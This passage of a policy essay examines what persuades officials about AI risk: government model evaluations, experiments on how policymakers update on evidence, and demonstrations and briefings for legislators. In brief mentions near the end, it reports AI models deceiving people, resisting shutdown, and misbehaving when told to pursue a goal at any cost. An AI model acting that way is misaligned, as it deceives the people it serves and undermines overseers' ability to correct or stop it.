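- whether the version it tested is the one the developer later released

The last of these matters because AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed considerably between two versions with the same name. Equal treatment matters because the government can help choose which organisations get a covered model early, and has shown it will restrict a particular company's models. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* argues that secret assessments are hard to contest. A developer that disagreed with the NSA might not know which score to dispute.

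Soon after the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who told it to stop. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) argues that CAISI's reports helped other researchers build better tests and warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

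CAISI published again that summer, with reports on GLM-5.2 and, jointly with AISI, on Kimi K3. Either officials had relented or the instruction did not cover Chinese models. These reports are useful to American businesses and also suit an administration that wants American AI to look stronger. The detailed official results for Mythos Preview came from Britain's AISI, which published both of its tests and listed their limits. AISI could test the model only because Anthropic gave it access.

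## Research on what persuades officials

Members of Congress saw Mythos in a live demonstration, and AISI published its measurements in reports. No experiment appears to have shown some serving officials a demonstration, given others an evaluation report, and compared what the two groups then believed. Researchers have instead studied which emails about AI get legislators' attention, how officials change their estimates after reading research, and what ordinary people infer from seeing an AI system get one thing right.

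### Stories and fact sheets

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly sent each office a story about AI, expert information with a fact sheet, or plain background on the think tank. Some stories were about competition between the United States and China, and others were about ethics, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams, which Schiff and Schiff blame on facial recognition. Every email also invited recipients to a webinar on AI in December 2021.

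The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the plain email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The gap between the two is too small to show that stories work better. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 offices had responded to the plain email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. Offices in states with little experience of AI legislation responded more, and ethics interested them as much as economic competition did.

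A click shows that somebody in the office was curious, but that person may have been an assistant and may have disagreed with the story. Some of the increase may also have occurred because a story or a fact sheet is a more tempting link than a think tank's home page. The experiment is good evidence that one vivid case can get an official's attention as well as expert information can, even on a technical subject, but it did not measure what anyone believed about AI.

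### How officials update on research

Two experiments measured officials' beliefs about social programmes, not AI. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) questioned 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Only 21% were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers and aid agency employees.

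Each person estimated how far a programme, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrolment, by spreading probability over a range of possible effects. They then saw hypothetical study results that were better or worse than their own estimate, with a wide margin of error, a narrow one or none, and estimated again. Vivalt and Coville compared the answers with the standard rule for combining an old estimate with a new result:

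new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate), where k = v / (v + w).

Here v is the variance of the old estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, and w is the variance of the new result. Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 percentage points, with a variance of 1, and a study then finds a gain of 4. If the study's variance is also 1, k is 0.5 and the official should raise the estimate to 3 points. If the study is much less precise, with a variance of 9, k is 0.1 and the official should raise the estimate only to 2.2.

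People in Vivalt and Coville's experiment did not distinguish enough between precise and imprecise results, and they changed their expectations more after good news than after bad. Together these errors could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule allows, and to be too confident about it. The policymakers began with higher and more confident expectations than the researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they updated, but with only about 84 policymakers, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

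If officials treat AI in the same way, they will give a single successful run nearly as much weight as a long series of tests. In the experiment, people paid more attention to precision when they saw the number of people studied instead of the equivalent margin of error. An AI tester could therefore partly address the problem by writing "3 of 10 attempts", as AISI did for Mythos, before giving any statistical range.

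For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues studied more senior officials: 764 from Brazilian municipalities, mostly mayors. They asked the officials to estimate how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores, then showed many of them the result of a real study. On average, the officials moved their estimates towards the result, and moved them further when the study was large, but about a quarter did not change their estimates. The researchers' rough calculations suggest that the officials gave too little weight to sample size, consistent with Vivalt and Coville's findings. Unlike Vivalt and Coville, they found little sign that officials gave more weight to good news, though their estimates on this point were imprecise.

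Their other experiment tested whether evidence changes policy. At a convention for mayors, they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on studies of reminder letters to taxpayers. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the chance of sending them by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so being invited raised it by about 4 points on average.

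This is the best evidence in the literature that measured results can change what elected leaders do, though it is weaker evidence about why. Both the mayors and their tax staff became more convinced that the letters worked, but Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the session may also have reminded mayors to care about tax, or that a recommendation alone might have worked as well. Reminder letters are also cheap and easy to introduce, unlike a licensing system for AI models. A skilled presenter explained the findings to the mayors in person, so evaluations can have some of the advantages of a live event.

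Officials may not care much who controlled the conditions of a test. Nakajima (2021) asked American state and local education officials to choose between studies with different features. They preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational studies. Officials who apply the same standards to AI will ask how many tasks a system passed and whether those tasks resemble their agency's work, but may not ask who chose the tasks.

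### What people infer from one success

An official watching a demonstration has to guess what else the system can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses from people on an online survey platform. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw it answer a different question, rightly or wrongly, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, from law to arithmetic.

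For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. A right answer about a television comedy, for example, did not affect what they expected of it in arithmetic. People seem to extend a success mainly to tasks they think are related, which corrects Brooks's law that they immediately assume wide competence.

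Those assumptions were often wrong for AI. People who saw a model calculate a quantity in economics became more confident that it could do a basic sum, which it then got wrong. People also gave more weight to failures than to successes. Vafa and colleagues trained a program on the participants' answers, and it predicted that people would revise an estimate 46% of the time after the model gave a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

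The paper concludes that more capable models can mislead people more when mistakes have serious consequences. The researchers scored how well people's predicted expectations matched what eight models could actually do. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, for users who would rely on a model if it was more likely to be right than wrong. For users who demand 99% confidence, scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, with GPT-4 the lowest. That gap is too small to support much of a conclusion, and all eight models are now old.

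Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, explain the pattern by what they call human projection, the assumption that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school maths problems and asked 911 participants to predict its answers. Participants expected it to do worse on the problems that people found hard, but it did not. When 10% more people failed a problem, participants put ChatGPT's chance of solving it about 3 percentage points lower. They also raised their expectations more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one, and lowered them more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

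A presenter who wants to impress officials should therefore choose a task that humans find very difficult, such as beating a Go champion or a fighter pilot, even though the task's difficulty for humans is not evidence that the system has general ability.

In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people repeatedly assign problems to a human or an AI and see whether each was solved correctly. After 60 rounds, participants decided who should do ten easy problems and ten hard ones. These were the average results they could expect:

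| Who does the work | Correct out of 10 easy problems | Correct out of 10 hard problems | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans do both | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| AI does both | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Humans do the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |

When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box". Each group had only about 59 people, but the result suggests that presentation can affect judgement even after people have seen dozens of results. IBM called its 1954 computer an electronic "brain" and gave its quiz machine a human name, which may have encouraged the same mistake.

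People can also reject a good AI system because they project human traits onto it. In one experiment, 905 current or expectant parents saw useless answers from a real parenting chatbot, most of whose answers were good. Some of the useless answers were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others were stranger, such as recommending baby food. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the understandable mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones.

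*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also supports Brooks's view. Its participants expected an AI system's abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence against this. None of these experiments tested officials. Officials have advisers and more time to think, but less time to try a system repeatedly than a participant with 60 rounds of practice.

### Using AI, reading about it and hearing a talk

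Vafa and colleagues measured beliefs before and after a single answer. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, gave people more exposure to AI but measured their attitudes only afterwards. In July 2023 they had 1,041 British adults improve an email, judge two arguments and answer questions about a difficult text. They told a random half to use ChatGPT and the other half not to, so the second group's attitudes show roughly what the first group's would have been without it.

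People who used ChatGPT were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want government limits on it. They were no more worried about their own jobs. The researchers designed the tasks to show off what the technology could do, so this was close to a randomised trial of a favourable demonstration. The result suggests people can become more impressed by AI and less afraid of it at the same time. Tasks designed to show AI doing harm might well have had the opposite effect.

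However, experience of AI does not always change political views. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv hired more than 1,500 American workers and gave some of them an algorithm as a boss. The algorithm affected how satisfied the workers were and how well they worked, but not whether they wanted governments to use AI in policing, welfare or education. Reading expert commentary on AI's benefits or risks did change their views, and the change was still visible days later. The two experiments are compatible because having an algorithm as a boss reveals little about how well AI would run a welfare system, while expert commentary addresses that directly.

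Officials now have more experience of using AI themselves. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a Penta Group survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, in which 27% said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Someone who uses a chatbot every week may be harder to impress with a demonstration, but may also wrongly assume that an agency's unreleased model has the chatbot's weaknesses.

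The most recent before-and-after study concerned a talk about the dangers of AI that included no demonstration of an AI system. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin then put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came. Among the 89 who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

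| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The study had no comparison group. The surveys were about an hour apart, so the event probably caused most of the change, but Kestin and Soares could not separate the effect of the arguments from social pressure to agree with the speaker. They also did not check whether the change lasted. The audience had chosen to come and was already far more worried than most AI researchers. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper. The study is reasonable evidence that a talk can change the views of newcomers more than those of people who know the arguments, but not that it would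 persuade a sceptical committee.

### Briefing lawmakers

Several groups have demonstrated AI directly to legislators. On 24 February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, brought research teams from 14 universities to a House office building. Representative Bill Foster and congressional staff tried tools that designed new viruses, faked voices and misrepresented where drones were deployed, according to the group's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025). The group said it was confident the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass legislation, but it reported no survey of what visitors believed before or after.

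CivAI, a nonprofit founded by two software engineers, personalizes its demonstrations, as the ACLU did with members of Congress. It showed California legislative staff a cloned voice and image of Josh Lowenthal, a state assembly member who had agreed to it. Lowenthal called the presentation "a wake-up call for policymakers" in Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. Michael Moore, an Arizona election security official who used CivAI's tool to train others, said more people told him, "Oh wow, I really get it now". These reactions are probably sincere, but Lowenthal was a technology entrepreneur who already sat on the privacy committee. Nobody tested what Moore's audience understood afterward.

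ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has published the most detailed account of a briefing campaign. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings in Britain between September 2024 and February 2026. She met parliamentarians in 126 of the briefings and only their staff in the other 14. By the end, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a statement that mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Parliamentarians and staff who saw the statement early on had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

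A politician risks more by signing publicly than by offering a compliment after a meeting, so the signatures are better evidence than the reactions to CivAI. Some members also went on to call for a ban in parliamentary debates. But the number of supporters does not show how many members changed their minds, because ControlAI did not record what they thought beforehand, and some may have agreed already. García Martínez writes that support came much more easily after the first 40 or 50 names, because members saw colleagues they trusted joining in. A member may therefore have signed because of the names, the briefing or a constituent's email. Dividing the number of supporters by the number of briefings would not give a success rate either, because the campaign also spread to people ControlAI had never contacted.

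Testers who want officials to use their results face a similar problem of limited attention. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk on RAND's approach, Wei (2025) warns that a policymaker may have a minute for a one-page summary. Researchers at Britain's Evidence Week in 2026 had under five minutes to present, and few conversations followed the prepared script (Wymes, 2026, *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament*). Wei advises testers to explain what a score means for a specific danger and to name something the official could do about it, such as changing export controls. Officials should also see how far models have come in total, because each new model may look only slightly more dangerous than the last.

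Most of this is sensible, since a bare score means little to a busy legislator. Wei's advice on what to test is riskier. He suggests picking capabilities that will prompt officials to act, even if those are not the most worrying in isolation. An official who sees only the results most likely to alarm her will overestimate the overall danger, even if each result is accurate. Publishing the full list of what was tested, including the dull results, would reduce that problem.

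### Doubting the ability or doubting the danger

People who want governments to take AI risk more seriously disagree about how much demonstrations can help. One argument is that they persuade only people who doubt what AI can do. An official's estimate of the danger depends on two separate judgements, the chance that AI will be capable enough to do serious harm, and the chance that it would actually do so despite companies, governments and safeguards. Multiplying them gives the overall risk:

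| Official | Chance AI is capable | Chance of harm if it is | Overall risk | Overall risk if a demonstration raises the first chance to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the ability | 20% | 50% | 10% | 47.5% |
| Doubts the danger | 90% | 2% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the same event can shock one official and bore another. Technically minded sceptics have another reason to be unmoved. If researchers tell a model to pursue a goal at any cost and it then misbehaves, sceptics can say that the model did what it was told, and those who expected the result learn nothing from it.

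This pattern fits some reactions to Mythos. Sacks accepted the model's abilities but not the alarm about them. The bank demonstration impressed Garbarino, but he did not conclude that developers should slow down.

There are good replies to the argument. Many officials have not yet formed a view on either question, so a demonstration may be able to persuade many of them. García Martínez found parliamentarians very surprised to learn that no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive people or resist being shut down. A demonstration can also give direct evidence of danger if it shows a model causing harm that nobody asked for, or a company's safeguards failing. And people do not always separate the two judgements. South Korean newspapers, for example, reacted with alarm to AlphaGo, although it had shown only that it could play Go.

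The argument therefore holds for people who have already thought about AI's abilities and expect society to cope, but it is too strong for officials in general. For those who doubt the danger, evidence about how companies act and how well safeguards work is more relevant than another demonstration of what a model can do. The Harvard study suggests that arguments alone can also raise estimates of danger, at least among newcomers who choose to listen.

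An experiment on officials could settle much of this, and the political scientist Adam Zelizer has shown that legislators will take part in one. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes briefing about 75 members of a southern state legislature on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each member, so he could compare members who were briefed on a bill with members who were not.

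For AI, researchers could randomly assign officials to watch a live demonstration of a model or to have a presenter take them through an evaluation of it for the same length of time. Before the session and a month later, both groups would estimate how often the model succeeds at tasks they had not seen, and how likely it is to cause harm. Comparing the success estimates with real test results would show which format made officials more accurate, and the harm estimates would show which made them more alarmed. The researchers would need about 64 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. That is more than a single congressional committee could supply, but a small fraction of the 7,300 offices that Schiff and Schiff emailed.
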